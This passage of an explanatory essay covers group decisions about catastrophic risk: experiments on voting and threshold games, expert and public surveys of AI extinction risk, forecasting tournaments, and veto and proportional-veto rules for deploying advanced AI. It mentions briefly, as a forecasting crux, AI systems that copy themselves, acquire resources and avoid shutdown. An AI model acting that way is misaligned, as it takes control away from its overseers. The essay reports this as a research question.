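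Suppose one member learns in the first round that she will win. Each of the others now has only a one-in-three chance of winning. If they continue and either of them gets good news, there will be two votes for adopting the project, and the third member will probably lose. An undecided member therefore expects about 346 tokens from continuing and 350 from stopping. In theory, the two undecided members should stop the project, although the known winner would gain about 46 tokens on average if they continued.

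Groups in this position stopped only 33% of the time. The incentive was weak (4 tokens, or about 20 cents), but groups also stopped 41% of the time when nobody had received good news, even though in theory they should have continued. They were responding to how good the news was and showed little sign of fearing that a new majority would trap them.

The second voting rule, which was meant to solve the problem by abolishing the middle vote, made the results worse. At the final vote, about a quarter of the members without good news voted to adopt the project, although they could expect only 140 tokens from it. When the group had just one known winner, adoption was a mistake, but groups without a middle vote still adopted the project 36% of the time, compared with 22% for groups with a middle vote. The middle vote had already ended some of the bad projects, but it also ended some good ones.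 Groups with at least two known winners adopted the project 94% of the time without a middle vote and 75% of the time with it. Overall, groups ended up about 3 tokens below the safe alternative with the middle vote and about 14 below it without.

Freer and colleagues call the problem overoptimism. They considered risk aversion and concern for others as explanations, but neither fits the votes. If members of a real group are similarly reluctant to give up on a technology, extra opportunities to stop a trial are useful even where they are harmful according to the theory.

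### Losing everything by missing a target

In another type of experiment, the group faces disaster unless enough members make a sacrifice. Countries or companies are in a similar position when each must hold back from developing a dangerous technology.

Manfred Milinski and colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2008, with thirty groups of six students. Each student received €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the group collected €120, a fair share of €20 each, its members kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, they lost all their remaining money with a probability that the experimenters announced at the start.

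| Chance of losing everything if the group misses the target | Each member's money if all give €20 | Average money if nobody gives anything | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | None of 10 |

Popular Science (2008) reported the result as a fifty-fifty chance that people would cooperate on climate change, but that figure applies only to the groups facing a 90% risk. At a 10% risk, a group that cares only about money should not try to reach the target. The failures at 90% are more worrying because those groups fell only slightly short, so their members gave up nearly half their money and then usually lost the rest.

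A student who believed the 90% figure would want the group to pay, while one who thought the figure was really 10% would not. But everyone in a group received the same figure, so comparing the groups doesn't show what would happen if these two students had to reach the target together.

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg examined two other kinds of uncertainty in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). In some of their groups, the players didn't know how much they would lose in a catastrophe. In others, they didn't know the threshold, which was the total contribution needed to prevent it. Groups that knew the threshold almost always avoided catastrophe, even when they didn't know the size of the loss, but cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain.

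A simplified example shows why. Ten people will each lose €15 if the group contributes too little, and each unit costs its giver €1. If the threshold is 150 units and the others are sure to give 149, the last unit saves its giver €15. If the loss is equally likely to be anything from €10 to €20, the last unit still saves its giver €15 on average. But if the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, another unit reduces the chance of the loss by only about one percentage point. That is worth €1.50 to the group but only €0.15 to the giver, so a selfish person won't pay €1 for it. A selfish person would give only if the possible thresholds covered a range of less than about 15 units.

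In a follow-up published in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg similarly found that groups often avoided catastrophe when the range of possible thresholds was narrow and almost never did when it was wide. Rivals developing a dangerous technology may therefore benefit more from finding out how much restraint is enough than from agreeing on exactly how bad a disaster would be. A warning that capabilities become dangerous at some unknown level may not restrain anyone if each developer thinks its own next step is unlikely to reach that level.

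Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* describes a later experiment by Milinski's team in which players cooperated less when they had to wait several weeks for the reward, and even less when the benefit went to future generations. Many of the people who would lose their future in a catastrophe belong to those generations.

### How far the results carry over

To reproduce Ana and Chen's disagreement in a laboratory, an experimenter would need subjects who have seen the same evidence and still disagree about the risk. Giving people different private clues isn't enough, because their disagreement may disappear once they share them. The experimenter could use a real event whose odds people already dispute, but wouldn't know the correct odds and so couldn't calculate which group had decided well. Announcing the odds would solve that problem but remove the disagreement.

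The possible losses are also too small, both in money and relative to the possible gains. In Milinski's game, a student who gave nothing could end up with €20 more or €20 less than a student who paid a fair share, so the ratio of loss to gain, *L* in the three-person vote, was 1. In Freer and colleagues' project, a winner gained 150 tokens relative to the safe option and a loser lost 300, so *L* was 2. For Ana and Chen, *L* is 50. To match that with a possible gain of €20, the experimenter would have to take €1,000 from an unlucky subject. Giving each subject €50 and offering a chance to win one more euro would produce the same ratio, but few people would care much about the extra euro, and at worst they would leave with only the money they brought.

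Repetition is a further problem because it lets subjects learn from mistakes they survive. The Princeton participants played 30 rounds and demanded more certainty in the second half than in the first. The George Mason groups played 15 rounds. With the middle vote, they ended up about 20 tokens below the safe alternative in the first five rounds and 8 above it in the last five. Without it, they went from 27 below to about 1 below. Anna Dreber, who co-wrote a commentary on Milinski's experiment, told Inter Press Service that the groups that failed could learn to reach the target if they played again. For a decision a group can make only once, the subjects' early rounds are probably a better guide than their averages across all rounds.

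## What experts and the public believe about AI catastrophe

A group deciding about advanced AI can't be told the odds, as participants in an experiment can, so it has to start from what its members believe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, considers it effectively zero. Surveys can show how common and stable such views are and how they respond to argument, but not who is right.

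### What AI researchers answered

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports on a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Some of them estimated the probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", each seeing only one of three versions of the question.

| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Width of the middle half of answers |
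|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 19 points |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 19.9 points |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 29 points |

The means are two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Depending on the version of the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. On a separate question about the long-run effects of human-level AI, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction.

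Respondents who read about loss of control of AI gave higher probabilities of extinction, on average, than those who read about AI advances in general. But loss of control is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. Naming a specific mechanism may have made the catastrophe easier to imagine. The 100-year limit made little difference, either because most respondents expected any catastrophe within a century or because they paid little attention to the limit.

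The medians for the two questions that researchers had also answered in 2022 didn't change, although researchers now expected human-level performance 13 to 48 years sooner. These answers could still be consistent, because neither of the two questions had a deadline. But on the question about long-run effects, the share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

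### How the event and the deadline change the answer

Experts give much higher probabilities when the catastrophe is smaller. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from late 2025. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments carried on as usual. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities.

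An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. The first threshold is far more severe than the second, because equating them would value a death at $100,000, less than half of what Jones's average American would pay for one year of life. Saeri and colleagues warn that some experts may have thought mainly about financial losses, which are easier to quantify. If so, the 21.5% is weak evidence about the chance of mass death. Its 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% describes the uncertainty in the panel's average, and individual experts could disagree much more widely.

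The experts also gave estimates for a scenario with practical safety measures. In that scenario, only five of the 24 risks stayed above 10%, though all stayed above 5%. So an expert may be unable to give a single *p* until the group says what precautions it will take.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a survey from May and June 2026 that used a much higher threshold, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute, which studies how people make predictions, regularly questions a panel of over 300 AI experts, 60 superforecasters (people with excellent records in short-term forecasting) and 1,400 members of the public. The experts' median estimates of the chance that AI would cause such a catastrophe depended on the deadline and the speed of progress.

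| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Two experts can agree on how dangerous each scenario is but report different risks because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. For Ana and Chen, whose cut-off is 2.0%, the slow scenario is borderline by 2100 and the rapid one is far too dangerous.

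The median expert gave a 62% chance of AI causing an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. A headline could truthfully report that experts put the risk of serious harm from AI at either 62% or 0.08%.

### The tournament of 2022

The widest organised debate on these questions was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. It brought together 169 experts and superforecasters and offered them money for persuading others. 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with the study's lead author, gives the main results.

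| Median forecast | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 | 12% | 2% |
| Year in which advanced AI arrives | 2046 | 2060 |
| World economy grows by more than 15% in some year before 2100 | 25% | 2–3% |
| Extinction from non-human causes, such as asteroids, by 2100 | 0.004% | Almost the same |

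The two groups agreed about asteroids and similar dangers with a historical record, so the experts weren't simply rating every risk higher. Both groups also expected advanced AI within a few decades. They disagreed mainly about how it would affect the world, including the economy.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their opinions because nobody could embarrass them over a forecast for 2100. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the distant future and overestimated how worried others were.

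In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, several participants offered more ordinary explanations, complaining about slow written exchanges with anonymous teammates and the effort involved. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may also have been unusual. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

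The organisers also found that members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in …") instead of percentages. The odds version included examples of very unlikely events, which may have caused part of the difference. A staff member of the institute thought the effect would be weaker among experts and superforecasters, but the tournament didn't test this.

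### What the first scores showed

By 2025 the organisers knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. On four measures of that progress, the experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. One of those results was an AI's gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. The experts had given it a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%.

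By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts predicted 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all the scored questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither did better than a simple rule that extended existing trends.

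A scheme like Critch's, which gives more influence to whoever predicts better, would therefore have rewarded the experts on the AI questions, but it would not have shown whose estimate of extinction was better. Participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their long-term risk estimates, so the most accurate forecasters were not clearly more or less worried than the rest. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Karger had expected this because people who disagreed sharply about AI risk had made similar forecasts for the next few years. Checking those forecasts can't show whose estimate for 2100 to believe.

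### Looking for the source of the disagreement

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group that had more time. It recruited 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, which some members attributed to growing public attention to the problem rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

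The participants' main task was to find *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates as much as possible. Suppose a worried person puts the risk at 25% and sees a one-in-five chance of a reassuring finding. The finding would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and its absence would raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 25%, as they should, because if she expected her estimate to fall on average, she should lower it now.

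One of the best cruxes was whether evaluators would find, before 2030, that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. Other facts that nobody thought of might narrow it more. But on this evidence, most of the disagreement will remain even after the two sides have checked everything they can by 2030.

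The rest of the disagreement came from broader expectations about the world. The sceptics assumed that things usually change slowly and that killing everybody would be difficult even for a powerful AI. They also had more faith that society could respond. The worried participants started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived, and were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps.

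The two groups gave much closer estimates on a different question, which covered the next thousand years and included a major fall in population or human well-being as well as extinction. The sceptics gave 30% and the worried group 40%. This suggests that they disagree less about whether AI will eventually do great harm than about when and in what form. Because the question changed both the period and the list of harms, the result doesn't show which change narrowed the gap.

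Each group could summarise the other's case well, so ignorance of the opposing arguments doesn't explain this dispute. Ignorance may matter more in the wider profession. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* finds that many AI experts who are highly skilled in machine learning know little about the basic concepts of AI safety. Teaching them those concepts might change their estimates, but the 22 participants in 2023 knew the arguments and their estimates still differed by a factor of more than 100.

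### How newcomers respond to an argument

People who are new to the subject are easier to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of an audience at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, the president of a research institute that warns of extinction from AI, gave a short talk on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then raised objections, and the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed the survey before and after the event.

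| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The average estimate rose from 50.5% before the talk to 56.9% after it, and people became more confident in their answers. The median before the talk was about 50%, ten times the AI researchers' median on a similar question. Most of that difference probably comes from who chose to attend, though Kestin and Soares had also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The study had no comparison group, the second survey came immediately after the talk, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. A talk by a sceptic might have lowered the same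 newcomers' estimates. An organiser who recruits ordinary citizens to deliberate about AI should therefore expect the choice of speakers to affect the citizens' estimates.

The answer options were also too coarse for some decisions. The lowest was "under 5%", so someone who put the probability at 0.1% and someone who put it at 4% would tick the same box, although a person with Ana's values should deploy at 0.1% and wait at 4%.

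### Polls of the public

Most national polls measure what people want rather than how likely they think a catastrophe is. In late September 2026, the AP-NORC research centre polled 2,140 American adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% held that view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. A quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow.

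*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), a report for the news site Semafor, covers a poll of 1,502 registered voters from earlier that month. Only half said that AI was moving too fast, and AI came last among 13 issues that they said they cared about. A new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against, commissioned the poll. A third September poll, reported in Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), found 68% support for a bill to pause AI that would also ban superintelligence. So a majority of voters may support a drastic measure on AI even though few consider it their top issue.

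The choice of respondents can matter as much as the wording. Kestin and Soares collected responses to a single statement, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024, and 93% of the audience at a Harvard talk agreed before hearing it.

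### Separating beliefs from values

Someone who says AI is moving too fast may think a catastrophe is likely, may think it is unlikely but unbearable, or may be worried about jobs. The survey of AI researchers has the same ambiguity. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* notes that respondents who called a scenario concerning might have meant that it was especially bad, especially likely, or both.

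Comparing two of that survey's questions gives a rough indication of the researchers' values. About 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. But only 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% preferred faster progress. If similar people answered both questions, at least 23% saw a risk of 5% or more and still didn't prefer to slow down. Some of them may have an *L* below 19, which would make a 5% risk acceptable to them. Others may doubt that slower progress would be safer, which is a belief rather than a value.

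Among the 22 participants in the 2023 project, one sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1% chance of most people dying called for the same policy as a 25% chance. Anyone who would refuse a 1% risk has an *L* above 99. But the median sceptic's estimate was 0.12%, and at that risk a person should deploy if *L* is below about 830. At the worried group's 20%, a person should deploy only if *L* is below 4. If *L* is between 4 and about 830, typical members of the two groups would vote opposite ways even if they shared the same values.

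After the 2022 tournament, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share when they divided an imaginary $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks. They agreed on this priority even though their estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI differed eightfold. The exercise only ranks AI against other dangers and doesn't show how much risk anyone would accept.

None of the expert surveys asked respondents for the highest risk they would accept for a stated benefit, such as doubling healthy life expectancy. Without that figure, it is hard to tell whether two opponents disagree about the facts, the stakes or both.

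### What the spread does to a pooled estimate

People usually handle scattered estimates by combining them. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, on the tournament's scored questions, the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's. But extinction forecasts are so spread out that the method of combining them can determine the decision.

Grilo (2024) examined 163 of the tournament's forecasts of AI extinction by 2100 in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*. Seven people, six of them superforecasters, gave exactly zero. The middle 90% of the other forecasts ranged from about one in a million to 37%. Grilo converted the forecasts into annual risks before pooling them, so his results need to be compounded over the 78 years to 2100 before they can be compared with 2.65%, the cut-off that follows from the average *L* of Ana, Ben and Chen.

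| Way of combining the non-zero forecasts | Risk by 2100 | Decision if this were the risk of deploying |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 8.9% | Wait |
| Median | 1.0% | Deploy |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 0.43% | Deploy |

Grilo left out the zeros, a single one of which would have brought the last figure down to zero.

Whose forecast a group uses can also determine its decision. With the same cut-off of 2.65%, a group would wait if it used the 3% forecast of the tournament's median AI expert, but deploy if it used the 0.38% forecast of the median superforecaster.

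## Veto rights for people who bear the risk

A veto lets a group act without agreeing on whose forecast to use. Chen puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% and would be among the victims. If he has a veto, he can prevent deployment even if every superforecaster agrees with Ana. Exposure to a risk does not obviously justify such power, since Ana and Ben face the same catastrophe and want to go ahead.

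### Reasons for a veto

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock imagine a person choosing a voting rule before she knows what the group will vote on. She expects *external costs*, which are her losses from decisions she opposes, and *decision costs*, which are the time and effort of reaching agreement. As the rule requires more people to agree, external costs fall and decision costs rise. External costs reach zero only under unanimity, because she can then veto any decision that would harm her. She should pick the rule with the lowest total of the two costs.

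For routine business, that rule is usually well short of unanimity. But if the group could do her severe damage, her external costs stay high until almost everyone has to agree. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that she may then accept collective decisions only under a rule close to unanimity, and otherwise prefer private choice. Their example is changing the permitted use of a plot of land, which may require the consent of nearly all the neighbours. Private choice would not protect her from a global danger, because anyone who wanted to deploy could go ahead. Unanimity would not protect her from a mistake that everyone shares.

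Democratic theorists start instead from the *all-affected principle*, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a right to take part in making it. This gives people a vote but not a veto, so it doesn't help Chen, who already has a vote and lost. Robert Goodin, a leading defender of the principle, writes in a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024) that it settles only who should vote. Other principles have to settle how the votes count.

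Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the weighting of votes*, argue that a person's vote should count in proportion to how much the decision affects their interests. Weighting votes this way wouldn't help Chen either. The gap between safe deployment and catastrophe is 51 for Ana and Chen and 11 for Ben, so if a safe deployment is worth the same to all three, deployment wins by 62 to 51. Chen has the same amount at stake as Ana and differs from her only in what he believes.

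Medical ethics comes closer to granting a veto. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the refusal is based on a poor estimate of the risk. If exposing people to a risk of death requires their consent in the same way, Chen can refuse without showing that his 30% estimate is right. However, a patient's refusal usually has little effect on other people, while Chen's deprives Ana and Ben of something they want.

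An interest in the outcome can't be enough to give someone a veto. *Self Determination and the All Affected Principle* quotes an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which four men propose to the same woman. Her choice matters greatly to all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. Chen's claim is stronger than a suitor's because his life is at stake, and he has a right to his life.

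A right to refuse every risk to one's life would still be unworkable. Almost everything people do puts somebody else in slight danger, so one pedestrian could forbid all driving. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. A common answer is that people may impose small risks on one another as part of a practice that benefits everyone. But even Ana's 0.1% is roughly eight times an American's yearly chance of dying in a road crash. The group would also have to settle its dispute about the odds before it could call the risk small.

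### Hold-outs and the cost of waiting

Anyone whose consent is essential can try to sell it. Suppose ten households must all agree to a project that would bring them a total gain of 100. If each demands 15 for its consent, they ask for 150 in total and the project fails, although everyone could have gained. In another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock explain that such bargaining becomes less profitable once a rule lets the group proceed without unanimous consent. They give the example of towns where the owners of 20% of the nearby property can block a change in land use. A developer there needs consent from the owners of only 80% of that property and can turn to another owner if one asks too much.

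The group could forbid payments for consent. This would remove the motive for holding out, but it would also prevent honest compensation. Chen estimates that deployment is worth −14.3 to him, and Ana and Ben together expect to gain only 1.40, so they can't offer him enough if their units are comparable. An opponent who was bluffing would also turn down their first offer, so the group can't easily tell a bluff from a sincere fear of the catastrophe.

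A veto also favours the status quo, although waiting can kill people too. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock accept that failing to act together can itself leave people worse off. In Bostrom's simplest model, someone with ten years left to live would launch a superintelligent AI at a risk of 48%. This person bears the risk of waiting. If everyone who bears a risk may block the option that causes it, this person can block waiting and Chen can block deployment, so the group has no permitted option.

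Defenders of a veto on action therefore need a reason to treat delay differently, and irreversibility is part of one. Delay is final for the people who die in the meantime, but the group can still change course for everybody else. This supports a temporary veto better than a permanent one. If a year's delay loses a tenth of the benefits, a veto that lapses after a year lowers Ana's expected utility by about 0.10, compared with 0.95 for a permanent one. Chen gains from the year only if the group uses it to learn something.

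### When almost everyone is affected

If everyone who bears a risk could veto it, more than eight billion people would have a veto over a risk to all of humanity. Even one in a million using it, for any reason, would produce over 8,000 objections, so individual vetoes over a global risk amount to a ban on taking it.

Even the all-affected principle, which would give affected people a vote rather than a veto, would include a very large number of people. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015) explains why, using an argument Goodin published in 2007. Suppose a project would harm one person and rejecting it would harm another. Nobody can say which of the two the decision affects until the group has made it, so both should take part. Almost any resource could also be used for something else that would help somebody else, so Goodin accepts that, in principle, the argument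 means giving "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world".

Goodin also argues that including too many people does no harm, because those with nothing at stake will vote at random and cancel one another out. But random votes rarely cancel out exactly. If a thousand affected people all vote no and a million others vote at random, the thousand still lose about 16% of the time. Lagerspetz adds that real outsiders often vote from prejudice or a trivial interest, and can easily outvote a small group. If Goodin were right, no region would have a reason to want autonomy. For a local danger, such as a waste site, this is an argument for giving the locals a veto, but with a global danger there are no outsiders to exclude.

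People not yet born may have the most at stake, but they can't take part. A government could appoint a guardian to hold a veto for them. Lagerspetz doesn't count this as participation, because the unborn can't authorise the guardian, though he allows that it might improve decisions. The guardian would also have to use someone else's *p* and *L*, since future people have stated neither. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, denies that present choices can affect people several generations away, in which case the principle would not entitle them to a vote. One possible reason is that a choice made today changes who will be born, so it leaves no particular future person worse off than they would have been. Even if that is right, an extinction would still kill everyone alive at the time.

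### Vetoes in proportion to numbers

In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed a compromise between majority rule and individual vetoes. Under his *proportional veto*, a group with a share *s* of the voters can block roughly a share *s* of the options. If there are *m* options, the exact number is

⌈*m* × *s*⌉ − 1,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The group has to use this quota on options that all its members rank at the bottom. The options that no group can block form the *proportional veto core*. According to *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020), it always contains at least one option.

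Suppose that 100 people must choose among five plans for a technology: immediate release, release under licence, staged trials, research only, and a ban. Of these people, 55 rank the plans in that order and 45 rank them in the opposite order. Under majority rule, the 55 get immediate release. Under the proportional veto, the 45 can block ⌈2.25⌉ − 1 = 2 plans, and the 55 can also block two. The 45 block both kinds of release, the 55 block the ban and the research-only plan, and staged trials remain.

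The members of a blocking group must agree on which options are better, because otherwise vetoes could rule out every option. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) examines a stronger version in which each member only has to prefer enough other options, whatever they are. Ana might rank release first, trials second and a ban third, while Chen ranks them in reverse. He would then veto release, she would veto the ban, and together they would veto trials because each prefers another option, so no option would be left.

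With only two options, Moulin's rule gives minorities no protection. The quota is then ⌈2*s*⌉ − 1, which is zero unless *s* is more than one half, so only a strict majority can block anything. Chen is a third of the group and can't block deployment, while Ana and Ben together can block waiting. If there were four options, each of the three voters could strike out one. Chen would strike out immediate deployment, and the group would have to choose from the plans left after Ana and Ben had used their vetoes.

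Whoever writes the list of options can therefore decide how much a minority can block. If the list contains one plan for deployment and nine timetables for waiting, any group of more than 10% of the voters that ranks deployment last can block it. With nine plans for deployment and one for waiting, opponents need more than 90% of the voters to block all nine. The rule works well when the options differ in substance, as with the staged trials above, which gives a divided group another reason to look for plans between deploying and waiting.

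### Consent to one option at a time

A society often needs to decide which options are acceptable before anybody chooses among them. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem collective consent. In its model, each person ranks the options and says which are acceptable. The society may then accept every option, several, or none.

They give three reasons for withholding consent from an option: too few people may accept it, it may burden a minority disproportionately, or a clearly better option may be available. A simple threshold, such as approval by half the voters, addresses only the first. It treats scattered, mild objections the same as united opposition from a group that ranks the option near the bottom.

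Their rule for protecting minorities is the *Disapproval Veto Core*. A group with a share *s* of the voters blocks an option if two conditions hold:

1. All its members prefer the same other options to this one, and those make up more than 1 − *s* of the whole list.
2. None of its members finds the option acceptable.

The first condition is essentially Moulin's. The second prevents people from vetoing options they find acceptable. Without it, a society may reject options that almost everybody accepts and keep one that nobody accepts.

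This rule protects minorities but doesn't require much support. An option that hardly anyone accepts can survive if its opponents are too divided to form a blocking group. Dong and colleagues therefore propose a variant, the *Approval-Weighted Veto Core*, which compares the number of objectors with the number of people who accept the option instead of with the whole electorate. The blocking condition becomes

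objectors/approvers > 1 − (share of the list that all the objectors prefer).

If everyone else approves, a tenth of the voters can block a ninth of the options, slightly more than under the unweighted rule. Four tenths of the voters can block two thirds of the options, compared with four tenths under the unweighted rule. An option passes only if at least half the voters accept it.

The two rules give different results for staged trials. If the 45 opponents in the earlier example find trials unacceptable, they can't block them under the unweighted rule. They prefer only two of the five plans to trials, and they would need to prefer more than 55% of the list. Under the weighted rule they can block trials, because 45/55, or 0.82, is more than 0.6. If the 55 supporters also find research and a ban unacceptable, no plan has society's consent.

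The variant also gives minorities some power when there are only two options. If all the objectors prefer waiting and everyone else accepts deployment, the objectors can block deployment once they make up more than a third of the voters. The rule then works much like a two-thirds supermajority for deploying, and Chen, who is exactly a third of the voters, just fails to block it. The same test applies to waiting, so if 40% find deployment unacceptable and 60% find waiting unacceptable, each side blocks the other's option. The group still has to do one or the other, so the default takes effect, as it does under an ordinary veto.

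Dong and colleagues applied the rules to 319 sets of four AI-written answers to ethical questions, 600 simulated elections, nine surveys from political elections, 60 sets of hypothetical kidney recipients, and 60 sets of moral policies for self-driving cars.

| Rule | Let through an option that a minority should have been able to block | Let through an option that fewer than half accepted |
|---|---|---|
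| Approval by at least half | 50 of 319 AI cases, 115 of 600 simulations, 37 of 60 kidney cases | Never |
| Disapproval Veto Core | Never | 52 of 319 AI cases, and every political, kidney and car case |
| Approval-Weighted Veto Core | Never | Never |

The theorems guarantee each "never", but the failures they don't rule out are common in the data. In the typical political survey, 4% of voters approved of the least popular option that survived the unweighted rule. Even the weighted rule often let through options that some people rejected, although everyone approved of another option. Dong and colleagues fix this by adding a step that compares the options in pairs and removes those that lose to clearly better ones.

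The tests are less informative about catastrophes. Dong and colleagues assume that people report their attitudes honestly, and in the kidney and car cases they used each person's general priorities to calculate what that person would accept. None of the five collections depends on a disputed probability. A statement that an option is unacceptable, like a ballot, doesn't show whether the objection is based on beliefs or on values.

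### When one actor is enough

Vetoes are useless if any member of the group can take the step without asking. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, examine this situation. Several actors want only what is good for everybody, and each estimates whether a step would be beneficial. If it would really be harmful, the actor who overestimates it the most may still take it. With *N* actors who each make this mistake with probability *q*, independently of one another, the chance that somebody acts is

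1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ.

For ten actors and a *q* of 10%, that is 65%. The group errs because its most optimistic member decides for everyone, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that one person's mistake can block a good step when everyone has a veto, just as it can cause a bad one when anyone can act alone. If ten people can each veto a good step, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them will block it. Their examples include the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, who may cast some vetoes because they judge the common good differently, as well as out of national interest.

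| Rule for ten people who are each wrong 10% of the time | Harmful step goes ahead | Good step does not |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can act | 65% | 0.00000001% |
| At least six must agree | 0.015% | 0.16% |
| Any one can veto | 0.00000001% | 65% |

In the case of Ana, Ben and Chen, Ana decides if anyone can act, Ben decides under majority rule, and Chen decides if anyone can veto. Majority rule looks far better in the table than either of the other rules, but the table, like Condorcet's theorem, assumes that people err independently. If they all made the same errors, every figure would be 10%.

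A careful actor can allow for the unilateralist's curse without talking to the others. If she is about to act and nobody else has, the others have probably formed lower estimates, and she should lower hers. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high her original estimate must be in a model where the true values and the errors are both typically about 1 in size. A lone actor should go ahead if her estimate is above zero. With two actors the threshold is 0.54, and with four it is 1. This resembles a strategic voter's reasoning under unanimity, and it too works only if people trust one another's judgment.

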